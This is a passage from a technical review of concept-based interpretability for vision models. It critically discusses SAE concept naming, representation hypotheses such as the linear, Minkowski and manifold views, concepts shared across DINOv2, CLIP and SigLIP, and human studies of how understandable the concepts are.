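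The Matryoshka design caused a curious naming error. One atom fired on baked potatoes, but its nearest word was "Inspiron", a line of laptops. A more general atom already covered potatoes, so the specific one held only the remainder, which means little by itself. To correct this, Wittenmayer and colleagues look for an atom's parents, defined as atoms that are active in at least 75% of the cases where it is active, weighted by strength. They add the parents back before looking for a name. In its simplest form, with $b$ as the decoder's baseline, the rule is

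$$\text{name}_j=\arg\max_{v\in\mathcal V}\ \cos\Big(b+d_j+\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{parents}(j)}d_i,\ T(v)\Big)$$

They also added tens of thousands of concrete words and phrases to the vocabulary and tried each one as a noun, a verb and an adjective.

The names were tested on a set of everyday photographs. For the ten strongest concepts in each photograph, the language model GPT-5-mini judged whether the thing named was present. CFM's names were right 42.8 percentage points more often than names drawn at random from its list. The advantage was 26.2 points for a Matryoshka SAE on whole images and 20.4 for Discover-then-Name. The three systems also differ in vocabulary, SAE and input, so the gaps between them can't be attributed to the naming rule alone. The test checks only whether the name fits the picture, so a concept that fires on leashes but is named "dog" would usually pass.

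The cleaning step matters most for locating objects. Without it, CFM's average score for outlining objects from text prompts fell from 41.4 to 28.3, while ImageNet accuracy fell by only about a point. With it, CFM scored 41.3 in the main comparison, about the same as the 41.4 for the same model without an SAE. The method also worked on the larger SigLIP 2, where ImageNet accuracy was 86.2%, compared with 87.6% for the original model.

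Wittenmayer and colleagues still found naming errors. Some names were near misses, some referred to things that tend to occur together with the concept, and some were wrong because the right word was missing from the vocabulary. Shapes and textures that have no common word got the name of a similar-looking object, such as "pigs knuckles". A longer word list can fix the errors caused by missing vocabulary, but not those for concepts that have no common word.

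DINOv2's "Elsewhere" concepts would be hard for any of these methods to name. A concept that fires on the background when a rabbit is in the picture has no ordinary name. CLIP-Dissect averages over positions, so it would probably call the concept "rabbit", which would hide the surprising fact that it fires on the background rather than on the rabbit.

### Translators for models trained without text

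DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained without captions, so their vectors have no built-in relation to words. CLIP-Dissect can name their units, but it uses CLIP to choose the names, which therefore reflect CLIP's biases. For instance, Bhalla and colleagues noticed that the text on a sign dominated CLIP's description of one photograph.

A more direct solution is to add a text encoder to the vision model. *DINOv2 Meets Text* (Jose, Moutakanni and colleagues, 2024) keeps DINOv2 frozen and trains a text encoder to place captions near their images. It matches each caption to the CLS token joined with the average patch token, which helps with outlining objects as well as classifying whole images. Siméoni and colleagues did much the same for DINOv3, training the text encoder from scratch. This takes a fraction of the compute used to train CLIP, and it works well enough to suggest that features learned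 without labels already contain much of what captions describe. But good classification is weak evidence that the nearest word is right for an individual atom. The name also depends on the text encoder and the captions it was trained on.

Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, use a language model as the translator. SAEs for some language models come with a text label for each concept, which saves naming the visual ones from scratch. Their method, VISTA, sends the tokens of a frozen vision model through a trainable linear map into a frozen language model, which answers questions about the image. Training adjusts the map to minimise

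$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{text}}+\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{l\in M}\big\lVert \mathrm{SAE}_l(e^l)-e^l\big\rVert_2^2$$

The first term measures errors in the generated text. The second measures how poorly the language model's SAEs reconstruct the visual tokens $e^l$ at a chosen set of layers $M$. Minimizing it pushes these tokens towards combinations of labelled language concepts.

With DINOv2 and a small Gemma model, the extra term roughly tripled the share of cases in which a label matched something in the image. This criterion is lenient because only one of the three strongest concepts has to match. The token with the strongest response lay inside the right object's bounding box 92.7% of the time for DINOv2 and 20.1% for CLIP. Both are transformers, so the difference probably comes from their training. The result agrees with Baxevanakis and colleagues' finding that DINOv2's patch tokens retain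 their position much better than OpenCLIP's.

Kravets and colleagues then edited the concepts at an object's position, to remove the object from the language model's description or replace it with another. A language model scored 100 edits of each kind from 0 to 2, with full marks if the object changed and no false details appeared:

| Method | Vision model | Removing | Replacing |
|---|---|---|---|
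| SAE on whole-image vectors | CLIP | 1.06 | 0.65 |
| SAE on patches | CLIP | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| VISTA | CLIP | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| VISTA without the SAE term | DINOv2 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| VISTA | DINOv2 | 1.43 | 1.46 |

The SAE term clearly makes the edits work with DINOv2. VISTA's lead over the two older methods is harder to interpret, because they used CLIP, and VISTA did worse than both when it also used CLIP. Even successful removals can have odd results. When Kravets and colleagues removed a cat from a couch, the language model described a person sitting there instead.

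VISTA labels the visual tokens inside the language model, after they have passed through a map trained to make them fit those labels. The labels show what the language model can use from DINOv2's output, but they don't name the 32,000 atoms in DINOv2's own dictionary.

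## The shape of concepts and how far models share them

Giving each atom its own name makes sense only if a concept is a single direction, as TCAV, matrix factorisation and SAEs all assume. If a model stores "lighting" or "the angle of a curve" in a shape with more than one dimension, these methods will find fragments of it, and a better rule for naming atoms won't fix that.

### The linear representation hypothesis, stated exactly

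In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel and colleagues turn the linear representation hypothesis into conditions that one can check. A token $x$ with $n$ entries satisfies it if there are $c$ atoms $d_j$, each of length 1, such that

$$x=\sum_{j=1}^{c}z_j d_j,\qquad c\gg n,\qquad \max_{i\ne j}\,|d_i\cdot d_j|\le\varepsilon,\qquad \#\{j:z_j\ne 0\}\le k\ll c$$

In words, there are many more concepts ($c$) than neurons ($n$), any two atoms are nearly perpendicular, and only a few concepts ($k$) are present at a time. In the DINOv2 dictionary, $n$ is 768, $c$ is 32,000 and $k$ is about 8.

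That dictionary can't test every condition, because Fel and colleagues assumed the hypothesis when they fitted it. They chose $c$ and $k$ before training, so the SAE would have met the conditions on size and sparsity whatever DINOv2's representations were like. The dictionary can still test how well the sums fit the tokens and how the atoms are arranged.

The fit is good, and most pairs of atoms are only weakly correlated, as the hypothesis requires. But the atoms are less evenly spread than random vectors. Two random vectors in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in absolute value. The dictionary has many more pairs with a large cosine than a random set would, and its atoms are concentrated in fewer dimensions. If the model packed its concepts to minimise interference, the atoms would be spread more evenly than random vectors.

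This is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it looks. The dictionary is archetypal, so its atoms share whatever real tokens have in common, including the large average component that Brzozowski and Chung noticed in DINOv2's activations. Fel and colleagues also point out that training a dictionary to minimise squared error places more atoms in the directions along which activations vary most. An ordinary SAE on centred activations would be a fairer test.

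Some pairs of atoms point in almost exactly opposite directions, such as those for white and black shirts, or for vertical and horizontal lines. These pairs break the rule about near-perpendicular atoms as badly as possible, but they may be harmless. An SAE's codes can't be negative, so it needs two atoms to represent an axis from white to black, whereas signed codes would need only one. The practical risk is in searching or clustering by cosine similarity, which makes the two ends of an axis look like the least related concepts in the dictionary.

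Concepts that matter for the same task also resemble one another. Fel and colleagues took the 100 most important concepts for each of classification, segmentation and depth estimation. Within each group, the atoms were more alike than randomly chosen ones and lay mostly in a low-dimensional subspace, especially for segmentation and depth. Part of this similarity comes from how they selected the concepts, because an atom ranks highly when it points along one of the task head's weight vectors. Atoms that point along the same few vectors must be similar.

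One might also expect concepts that often occur together to have similar atoms. Fel and colleagues found only a weak link, with a correlation of 0.28 between how strongly two concepts fire together and how similar their atoms are. That accounts for 8% of the variance, and even this may be partly an artefact. With codes $Z$ and atoms $D$,

$$\sum_{i,j}(Z^{\mathsf T}Z)_{ij}\,(DD^{\mathsf T})_{ij}=\lVert ZD\rVert_F^2$$

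The left side sums the product of co-activation and similarity over every pair. The right side is the total squared length of the rebuilt tokens, which is always positive. So any dictionary that rebuilds its data tends somewhat towards a positive correlation between co-activation and similarity, as Fel and colleagues note.

The results depart most clearly from the hypothesis where the SAE had less influence. The SAE learned three position concepts that fire on the whole data set, even though its training rule favours sparsity. Fel and colleagues also examined the patch tokens of single images without any dictionary, and found that a few principal components explained most of the variation. When the patches are coloured by these components, the colours change smoothly across an object and more abruptly at its edges. This smoothness remained after they removed the directions that encode position.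 A sparse sum of independent directions could produce this pattern, but the hypothesis does not predict it.

### Tokens as sums of mixtures

Fel and colleagues propose an alternative, the Minkowski representation hypothesis. A Minkowski sum of two shapes is the set of all points obtained by adding a point from one to a point from the other. Under this hypothesis, a model has a number of landmark vectors, called archetypes, arranged in groups. Each group that is active in a token contributes a mixture of its archetypes, and the token is the sum of these mixtures:

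$$x=\sum_{i\in S}\;\sum_{j\in T_i}w_j\,a_j,\qquad w_j\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{j\in T_i}w_j=1$$

Here $T_i$ is a group, $a_j$ is an archetype, and $S$ is the small set of active groups. For a patch showing a rabbit's flank, the animal group might contribute 0.8 rabbit and 0.2 fox, and the colour group 0.6 brown and 0.4 white. The patch's token is the sum of the two mixtures.

The formula looks much like a dictionary, except that the weights in a group must sum to one. In an SAE, a token can contain any amount of "brown". Here it can be at most entirely brown, and it can become browner only by becoming less white. A concept is therefore a point, or the region around it, rather than a direction that extends indefinitely.

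This would change how one should edit a model. Suppose brown is $(1,0)$ and white is $(0,1)$, so that the colour part of the rabbit token is $(0.6,0.4)$. Ordinary steering adds a multiple $t$ of the brown direction, which gives $(0.6+t,\,0.4)$. The distance to brown falls from 0.57 to a minimum of 0.4 at $t=0.4$ and then grows, so the edited token never reaches brown. For every positive $t$, the token also lies off the line between the two colours, which contains all their mixtures. Moving the token towards the brown archetype instead, by adding $(0.4,-0.4)$, puts it exactly on brown, and there is no reason to go further. Fel and colleagues suggest that this could explain why the benefits of steering often level off or reverse when the edit is too strong.

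The best argument for the hypothesis comes from how attention works. Each head outputs a weighted average of the vectors it reads, and the layer adds these averages up. Fel and colleagues prove that the output is still a sum of this kind when a linear map is applied after each head.

The proof supports only part of the hypothesis, though. The vectors a head mixes change from image to image, whereas archetypes such as "rabbit" and "brown" are supposed to be fixed. All the heads contribute to every token, so the proof doesn't show that only a few groups are active. The layer also adds its output to the token's existing vector, and an MLP follows. The argument does identify a cause, which would apply to any transformer, including a small one trained on labels. Fel and colleagues suggest a second cause specific to DINOv2, whose training compares images and patches with two sets of 128,000 learned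 prototypes.

They call their experimental evidence preliminary, which is right:

- Straight lines between two tokens soon leave the region where real tokens lie, while paths that hop between neighbouring tokens stay close to it. Such paths consist of real tokens, so they could hardly do otherwise, and any curved set of data would give the same result.
- Mixtures of only 10 archetypes rebuild an image's tokens more accurately than the SAE. But each image gets its own 10 archetypes, whereas the SAE has to use one dictionary for all images.
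- After clustering, the archetypes form groups that tend to be active together. In the SAE's codes, however, Fel and colleagues found little sign of such groups.

If the hypothesis is true, one can't recover the groups from a layer's activations alone. For example, a regular hexagon is the Minkowski sum of two triangles pointing in opposite directions, but also of three line segments. Someone who sees only the hexagon can't tell whether the model combines two groups of three archetypes or three groups of two. Fel and colleagues conclude that concept methods should also use the attention weights and earlier layers, which contain information missing from the sum.

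### Curved concepts

Mixtures of archetypes have flat sides, but many visual properties are curved. For example, a line's orientation returns to its starting value as the line rotates. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes a token as a sparse sum of points, each from its own manifold, here a smooth curve or surface of few dimensions. If every manifold is a ray from the origin, this reduces to the linear representation hypothesis.

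An SAE can represent a ring with a few atoms that span its plane and are active all the way round, or it can divide the ring into arcs and assign an atom to each. Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on the language model Llama 3.1 8B and found an untidy mixture of the two, with far more atoms than the manifolds had dimensions. For calendar years, some atoms responded to the decade and others to years with the same final digit.

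This offers another explanation for why SAEs are unstable. There are many equally good ways to cut a ring into arcs, so two training runs can find the same ring and still share few atoms. It would also explain why editing one atom often works badly, since moving an activation along a single direction takes it off the ring. Both explanations are plausible for vision models, but the experiments used only language and synthetic data.

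The same research group then looked for manifolds in vision models with *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026). Their block-sparse featurizer is an SAE whose atoms come in blocks of $b$. With $D_g$ as the atoms of block $g$ and $z_g$ as its $b$ codes, which may be negative, it rebuilds a token as

$$\hat x=\sum_{g\in S}z_g D_g$$

where $S$ contains the $k$ blocks with the largest $\lVert z_g\rVert$. The length of $z_g$ shows how strongly the concept is present, and its direction shows which version of the concept it is. With $b=1$, each block is a single direction again.

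Larger blocks always reconstruct the tokens better, so accuracy can't show how large they should be. Fel and colleagues instead counted the bits needed to transmit each token of a Base-size DINOv3 to a fixed accuracy, including bits for the codes, the remaining error and the dictionary. Many of these bits specify which atoms are active. Picking 24 of 30,000 atoms takes about 278 bits, while picking 8 of 10,000 blocks of three takes 91. Blocks of two to four atoms needed the fewest bits in total at every dictionary size and sparsity tested. Even when each block was allowed 16 dimensions, the average block used only about three.

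The bit count somewhat overstates how many bits SAEs need, because it treats all combinations of active atoms as equally likely. Atoms that regularly fire together could be encoded in fewer bits. The finding that blocks leave most of their 16 dimensions unused doesn't depend on how the bits are counted, so it is the better evidence that DINOv3's concepts typically have a few dimensions.

In InceptionV1, a convolutional classifier also known as GoogLeNet, earlier researchers had found neurons that each detect curves at a particular angle. SAEs added atoms for some of the missing angles. A single block covered all 360 degrees, and its activations traced a closed loop as the curve rotated. InceptionV1 is small, has no attention and learned from class labels, so curved concepts don't require the scale, attention or self-supervised training that separate DINOv3 from it.

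The other example is lighting in DINOv3. Fel and colleagues rendered twelve 3D objects, including a rabbit and a teapot, while moving a virtual sun around them. They ranked every block by how closely it followed the light. The strength of one block tracked the amount of sunlight on the object at every height of the sun, and another block tracked the cast shadows. Picking the best of many blocks always makes the result look stronger, but these two responded to the light on all twelve objects.

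A ring is also a problem for the strict form of the Minkowski hypothesis. The average of two opposite points on a ring is its centre, which corresponds to no angle. If archetypes form a polygon around the ring, every point on the ring is a mixture of them, but most of the possible mixtures would never occur.

### Four transformers with different training

If a concept can have any shape, comparing two models by the cosine similarity of their atoms could miss a good deal. It is also impossible to do directly, because the entries of two models' tokens have no common meaning. Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalars*, avoid both problems by treating each concept as a cloud of tokens of arbitrary shape. They reduce the tokens to at most 50 dimensions with a non-linear method, find dense clusters, and record how strongly each token belongs to each cluster. To compare two layers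 or models $P$ and $Q$, they take every pair of the $N$ tokens and ask whether both group the pair in the same way:

$$\text{alignment}=1-\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big|\,d_P(i,j)-d_Q(i,j)\,\big|$$

Here $d_P(i,j)$ measures how tokens $i$ and $j$ compare in their cluster memberships in $P$.

They tested this definition of a concept by checking how often a layer's closest match was a neighbouring layer, as it should be. On patch tokens, the method tied with K-means on two models and beat it by only one layer out of eleven on the other two. PCA beat both on DINO. The method's advantage was clearer for CLS tokens. The test therefore gives little support to the idea that patch concepts are curved, although the method is good enough for comparing models.

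The four models were Base-size vision transformers with 16-pixel patches: one trained on class labels, CLIP, the original DINO, and a masked autoencoder (MAE). Their early layers were more alike than their late ones, and DINO and the MAE were more similar to each other than to the other two. In the MAE, DINO and CLIP, concepts changed gradually from layer to layer, with a modest break around the middle. In the label-trained model, they changed abruptly between layers 9 and 10, where its clusters began to match ImageNet's classes.

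At layer 11, the label-trained model's concepts were also the least organised by meaning. In the other three models, concepts for different dogs lay near each other, and in DINO and the MAE, concepts for necks, shoulders and legs did too. In the conference version of the paper, Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that more supervision tends to reduce semantic organisation. They suggest that pushing similar classes apart helps a classifier avoid confusing them.

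This is one of the better-controlled comparisons in the field. The models share an architecture and size, and all but CLIP trained on the same ImageNet pictures, so the training objective is the most likely cause of the differences. But the evidence for semantic order is a visual impression of a map, and some of the apparent disorder could come from the reduction to fewer dimensions, which distorted the label-trained model's late layers more than any others. The result is also mainly a contrast between class labels and the other training objectives, and doesn't establish a steady decline from the MAE through DINO and CLIP to labels.

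### One dictionary for several models

Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, take a more direct approach and train a single set of concepts for DINOv2, SigLIP and a supervised vision transformer. Each model has its own encoder and its own atoms, but concept 17, for example, has to mean the same thing in all three. At each training step, they pick one model $i$ at random, encode its final-layer tokens $A^{(i)}$, and use the resulting codes to rebuild the tokens of every model:

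$$\mathcal L=\sum_{j=1}^{3}\big\lVert A^{(j)}-\Psi^{(i)}(A^{(i)})\,D^{(j)}\big\rVert_F$$

$\Psi^{(i)}$ is the encoder for model $i$, and $D^{(j)}$ holds the atoms for model $j$. SigLIP's codes do well only if they contain the information needed to predict DINOv2's tokens for the same image.

The three models share concepts, at least to some extent. Each model's codes predicted the other models' tokens better than always guessing the average token, which is a low bar. Of the 6,144 concepts, more than 1,000 fired about equally often in all three models, and very few fired almost exclusively in one. The shared concepts include the colour yellow, dogs' faces and bolts.

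A concept can fire equally often in different models but on different patches, so Thasarathan and colleagues also counted how often a concept fired in all three models at the same place in the same image. For roughly the 100 most important concepts, this happened in more than half of the cases. Over the top 1,000, the average was 27% of DINOv2's firings, 33% of the supervised model's and 34% of SigLIP's. The models therefore share a core of concepts but use many others on different occasions.

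They also report that the most widely shared concepts are the most important, with a correlation of 0.63, or 0.89 among concepts that fired together at least 1,000 times. Much of this correlation probably comes from how they define importance. They base it on a concept's average activation, and a concept that fires often will usually have both a high average and many joint firings. Their measure also reflects how much a concept helps to reconstruct the tokens, which may differ from its effect on any output.

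Only 23% of the universal dictionary's concepts for SigLIP, 26% for DINOv2 and 38% for the supervised model had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.5 in an ordinary SAE trained on that model alone. Thasarathan and colleagues take this as a sign that joint training finds concepts that separate training misses. But two ordinary SAEs trained on the same model also disagree a great deal when only the random seed differs. The paper doesn't report that comparison, so one can't tell whether the unmatched concepts are new or result from this instability.

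The few concepts specific to one model are perhaps more informative, because the training objective discourages them. DINOv2's concepts respond to lines converging towards a vanishing point, tilted views, and the corners and top faces of boxes. Some of SigLIP's respond to both an object and its written name. All three models are transformers, so architecture can't explain these differences. The models' objectives can, since DINOv2 is trained to match different crops of a scene and SigLIP to match images with captions. But the training images also differ, and this experiment can't separate the effects of objectives and images.

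### Shared concepts in video models

In the VTCD study, Kowal and colleagues compared four video transformers by location. They found concepts in each model separately and then looked for sets of four, one from each, that cover the same parts of the same videos. With $B_m$ as the region that the concept from model $m$ covers, the score is

$$R=\frac{|B_1\cap B_2\cap B_3\cap B_4|}{|B_1\cup B_2\cup B_3\cup B_4|}$$

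Using 30 videos and two kinds of action, they found 40 sets with an average score of 17.1%, compared with 0.6% over all possible combinations. But they had kept only sets that scored above 15%, so the average of those sets had to be above 15% too. Comparing the 40 sets with the best matches among shuffled concepts would show how many could arise by chance.

The matches form a sensible pattern. Early layers divide the video by position and time, and middle layers follow individual objects. Every model except TCOW, which learned from synthetic scenes, also had concepts that follow hands. In the deeper layers, three of the models, including a version of VideoMAE trained without labels, picked out a container before anything was dropped into it. Overlap in location can't prove that two concepts have the same content, because one model's concept for a hand and another's for a moving object may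 cover the same region.

### Concepts after adaptation

Users usually adapt a large pretrained model before applying it. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) studied whether the adapted model still has the original's concepts, using CLIP and an adaptation method called MaPLe. MaPLe keeps CLIP's weights fixed and trains a few extra tokens that are fed into the image and text networks. Because the weights are fixed, Lim and colleagues could use one SAE, with 49,152 concepts, for both the original and adapted models.

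For each class, they listed the concepts that were active on the most patches before and after adaptation. A concept counted as new if it had moved from low to high activity, and as lost if it had moved the other way. These are averages per class for five of their eleven data sets, on the classes MaPLe had trained on:

| Data set | High in both | Lost | New | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
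| Flowers | 10.81 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 56.3% | 88.1% |
| ImageNet | 11.05 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 69.9% | 73.8% |
| Human actions | 10.90 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 66.6% | 81.1% |
| Textures | 8.85 | 0.32 | 1.68 | 53.1% | 75.2% |
| Satellite images | 6.90 | 0.50 | 4.10 | 42.6% | 73.1% |

On flowers, accuracy rose by 32 points while the leading concepts hardly changed. Satellite images are the exception, with about four new concepts per class. Lim and colleagues conclude that adaptation mostly links existing concepts to the right classes. When they limited both models to the same small number of top concepts per class, MaPLe classified more accurately than CLIP.

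Results on untrained classes from the same data sets also suggest that MaPLe didn't make CLIP better at recognising flowers in general. Its accuracy on flowers it hadn't trained on fell slightly, from 69.3% to 68.4%. Across all eleven data sets, the change in accuracy on untrained classes ranged from a loss of 6.7 points to a gain of 4.0.

The experiment's design favours the conclusion in one way, because an SAE trained on the original CLIP can only represent concepts it already has atoms for, and anything new would end up in the reconstruction error. MaPLe also changes the text network, so some of the "remapping" may just be better class vectors from that network.

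Lim and colleagues didn't test full fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights and gives it much more freedom. When Dorszewski and colleagues trained transformers further on blood cells, the models' mix of concepts did change. A dictionary made for the original CLIP is therefore probably safe to reuse after prompt-based adaptation to everyday photographs. After full fine-tuning, or on unusual images, it would be wise to train a new one.

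## Whether people can understand the concepts found

A concept explanation is useful only if people can tell what the concept stands for. The classic papers included small tests of this, such as the odd-one-out task for ACE and the matching task for ICE, but those tests compared methods rather than models. To learn whether large pretrained models are harder to understand than older networks, researchers have to give people the same task on many models.

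### Choosing between two images

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, did this for nine models, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million. Two were vision transformers, and two were trained on 400 million captioned images.

The study tested about 84 randomly chosen single units per model. A unit was a channel in the convolutional networks and a neuron in the transformers. For each unit, participants saw nine images that activate it strongly and nine that activate it weakly. They then saw two new images and chose the one they thought activated the unit more, so guessing would be right half the time.

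Participants answered correctly about 80% of the time, and most differences between models were not statistically significant. Neither a larger model nor more training data helped. Participants did slightly worse with the ConvNeXt and the transformer trained on ImageNet than with GoogLeNet, the oldest model in the study.

The 80% accuracy also overstates how well people understood the units, because the two new images were the most extreme ones in ImageNet. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two ResNet50s with less extreme images, starting at the 99th percentile of activation, accuracy dropped sharply. People could recognise the few images that activate a unit most, but they had little idea how it responds to other images.

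### A flaw in the task

Participants can also pass this test by elimination. If the weakly activating examples include corn and one of the new images shows corn, the other image is the better choice, even for someone who doesn't know what the unit detects.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much this helps. They replaced the nine strongly activating images with images from the middle of the ranking (25,000th out of 50,000), which contain little or no information about the unit. Accuracy was 60.0% for ResNet50 (2,480 trials) and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a Base-size transformer with 32-pixel patches (1,840 trials), compared with the 50% expected by chance.

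Zimmermann and colleagues had reported 83% for ResNet50 and 80% for the transformer. Subtracting each model's own baseline gives

$$83-60.0=23.0,\qquad 80-53.6=26.4$$

so the transformer is now ahead. But a higher baseline also leaves less room for improvement. If we divide each gain by the room available, the two models are practically tied:

$$\frac{83-60.0}{100-60.0}=0.575,\qquad \frac{80-53.6}{100-53.6}=0.569$$

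Each baseline also has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so this task can't rank models that are three points apart, and the experiment is only weak evidence that the transformer is easier to understand. Both models learned from ImageNet labels, so the near-tie is no evidence that the transformer architecture makes single units harder to understand.

### Clicking and describing

Colin and colleagues then designed two tasks that participants could not solve by eliminating wrong answers. They tested six transformers: a Small and a Base model trained on class labels, and the Base versions of CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3.

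They tested SAE concepts instead of neurons. For each model, they trained a TopK SAE on the final patch tokens, with 38 concepts active per token. They also trained a linear classifier for ImageNet. To get comparable concepts, they ran the same 559 photographs through every model and took the three concepts that mattered most for the classifier's prediction on each photograph. This gave 545 to 1,305 different concepts per model.

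Participants saw each concept as a synthetic image that activates it strongly, nine photographs that also do, and a heatmap for each photograph. They then did one of two tasks:

- **Localizability:** click on the place in a new photograph where the concept should appear.
- **Semanticity:** describe the concept in a short sentence and rate one's confidence from 1 to 5.

About 440 people took part. Colin and colleagues analysed 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed their quality checks.

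They scored each click against a heatmap of the new photograph. Let $p$ be the share of pixels that are no brighter than the clicked one, and $p_\mu$ the share that are no brighter than the heatmap's average. The score is

$$s=\begin{cases}0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p<p_\mu\\[8pt] 0.5+0.5\,\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{1-p_\mu} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A click on the brightest pixel scores 1, and a click on a pixel of average brightness scores 0.5. If 80% of the pixels are below average and the clicked pixel is brighter than 90% of all pixels, the score is 0.75.

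The descriptions got two scores. Plausibility is the similarity, according to CLIP, between the description and crops from the nine photographs, where a description of some other concept would score about 0.19. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same concept. These are the medians for each model, with average confidence and with localizability multiplied by 100:

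| | Supervised, Small | Supervised, Base | CLIP | DINOv3 | SigLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localizability | 80.3 | 86 | 79.7 | 79.6 | 71.4 | 71 |
| Plausibility | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.266 | 0.260 | 0.253 | 0.259 |
| Agreement | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.440 | 0.458 | 0.443 | 0.433 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.51 | 3.41 | 3.38 | 3.68 |

All four large pretrained models scored below the supervised Base model on localizability, plausibility and agreement.

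Participants were most confident about DINOv2's concepts, although these had the lowest localizability and agreement. A concept can therefore look obvious in a set of examples and still be hard to find in another image, which is a reason for caution about galleries of striking examples, many of which come from DINOv2.

### How solid the gap is

All six models are transformers and five are the same size, so architecture can't explain the differences between them. That leaves pretraining, which includes both the training objective and the images. CLIP and SigLIP learned from captions and the DINO models learned without any text, so captions can't be the whole explanation either.

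However, the comparison at equal size depends on a single supervised model. The Small supervised model's localizability was barely higher than that of CLIP and DINOv3. Supervised transformers can also differ greatly from one another. Schaffer and colleagues found two with the same architecture and labels whose patch maps pointed in opposite directions, so a different supervised Base model might have scored quite differently.

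The heatmaps matter as well. They come from RISE, the masking method that Fel and colleagues used on DINOv2's "Elsewhere" concepts. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks against heatmaps from another masking method, HSIC, all the scores fell, and the supervised Base model's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4:

| Localizability | Supervised, Small | Supervised, Base | CLIP | DINOv3 | SigLIP | DINOv2 |
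|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored with RISE | 80.3 | 86.0 | 79.7 | 79.6 | 71.4 | 71.0 |
| Scored with HSIC | 69.2 | 73.8 | 72.2 | 72.4 | 57.8 | 64.9 |

Concepts from SigLIP and DINOv2 are clearly the hardest to localise with either method. The gap between the supervised Base model and CLIP or DINOv3 is less certain for clicks, but the descriptions support it better. When each of six other models replaced CLIP for rating plausibility, the supervised model still ranked first among the five Base-size transformers.

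Differences in SAE quality don't explain the results. SigLIP's SAE was the most accurate, with an $R^2$ of 0.90, compared with 0.72 for the supervised Base model, yet its concepts were among the hardest to understand. Stability doesn't explain the results either. When Colin and colleagues trained a second SAE from another random seed, 84% of DINOv2's concepts had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.5, compared with 50% of CLIP's. Counting only the concepts with a match changed each model's localizability by at most 3.3 points.

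The study covers only the last layer's output, and no model is larger than Base. It includes no convolutional network, so it can't show how the transformer architecture affects people's understanding of the concepts. The photographs, the SAE training data and the linear classifiers all came from ImageNet, which probably favors the models trained to classify such pictures.

Colin and colleagues also don't report running their own control on the clicking task. Someone who ignored the examples and always clicked on the main object might do quite well on a model whose concepts mostly depend on that object. Showing participants uninformative examples would measure how well they can do without help from the examples.

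A participant who clicks accurately may still not know where in the image the concept fires. For the "Elsewhere" concept for rabbits, a participant would see RISE heatmaps that highlight rabbits, click on the rabbit and score well, but wouldn't learn that the concept fires on the background.

The data from Colin and colleagues are too limited to support their conclusion that how understandable a model is has nothing to do with how capable it is. Localizability correlated at −0.48 with ImageNet accuracy and at −0.54 with accuracy at outlining objects. Neither correlation is significant, but with six models a correlation has to exceed about 0.8 in magnitude to reach significance. A moderate trade-off between capability and interpretability is still quite possible.

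### Why local concepts are easier

The best predictor of understanding was locality, which is how far a concept's response is confined to a small part of the image. Colin and colleagues measured it with a formula known as Hoyer sparsity. For a heatmap $x$ with $n$ pixels,

$$H(x)=\frac{\sqrt n-\lVert x\rVert_1/\lVert x\rVert_2}{\sqrt n-1}$$

where $\lVert x\rVert_1$ is the sum of the pixel values and $\lVert x\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. With four pixels, the heatmap $(1,1,1,1)$ scores 0, $(1,1,0,0)$ scores 0.59 and $(1,0,0,0)$ scores 1.

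Across the six models, average locality had a correlation of 0.91 with localizability, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. Local concepts may be easier to understand because the examples all highlight one small region, such as a dog's ear, that a person can point to and name. When a concept depends on half the picture, the person has to guess which of the many things in it the examples share.

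The scoring rule doesn't seem to create the link between locality and localizability, even though both measures come from RISE heatmaps. The expected score of a random click is about $0.75-0.5\,p_\mu$, which is 0.5 when half the pixels are brighter than average ($p_\mu=0.5$) but only 0.3 when a tenth are ($p_\mu=0.9$). Random clicks therefore score lower on local concepts than on diffuse ones. Plausibility, which doesn't involve clicks, had the strongest link with locality.

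But Zimmermann and colleagues tested a similar idea on single units and found no reliable relationship between how concentrated a unit's activation is and how well people did. This is compatible with the result from Colin and colleagues, which compares the averages of six models rather than individual units. Choosing between two whole images also doesn't require knowing where the unit responds. Checking whether the more local concepts within a single model are easier to understand could settle the question, but Colin and colleagues report only averages per model.

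They also found that people understood a model's concepts better when its broad similarity judgments, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or more like grass, were closer to a human's, with correlations of about 0.85. Agreement with people about fine visual differences, such as those between two species of butterfly, had no clear effect. They tried about ten possible predictors on only six models, so one or two could correlate by luck. Locality is the most credible predictor because its correlations were strong on all three measures.

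If locality does help people, training could encourage it. DINOv3's Gram anchoring keeps patch tokens from losing local detail, and DINOv3's localizability was 8.6 points higher than DINOv2's. But DINOv3 was also trained on different images, and the Base model was trained to imitate a much larger one. Comparing two models that differ only in Gram anchoring would show whether it caused the increase.

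### Earlier layers

In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, the researchers and 16 non-experts looked at examples for SAE concepts and single neurons from a transformer, without knowing which was which, and judged whether each was interpretable. Both groups rated the SAE concepts higher at every layer.

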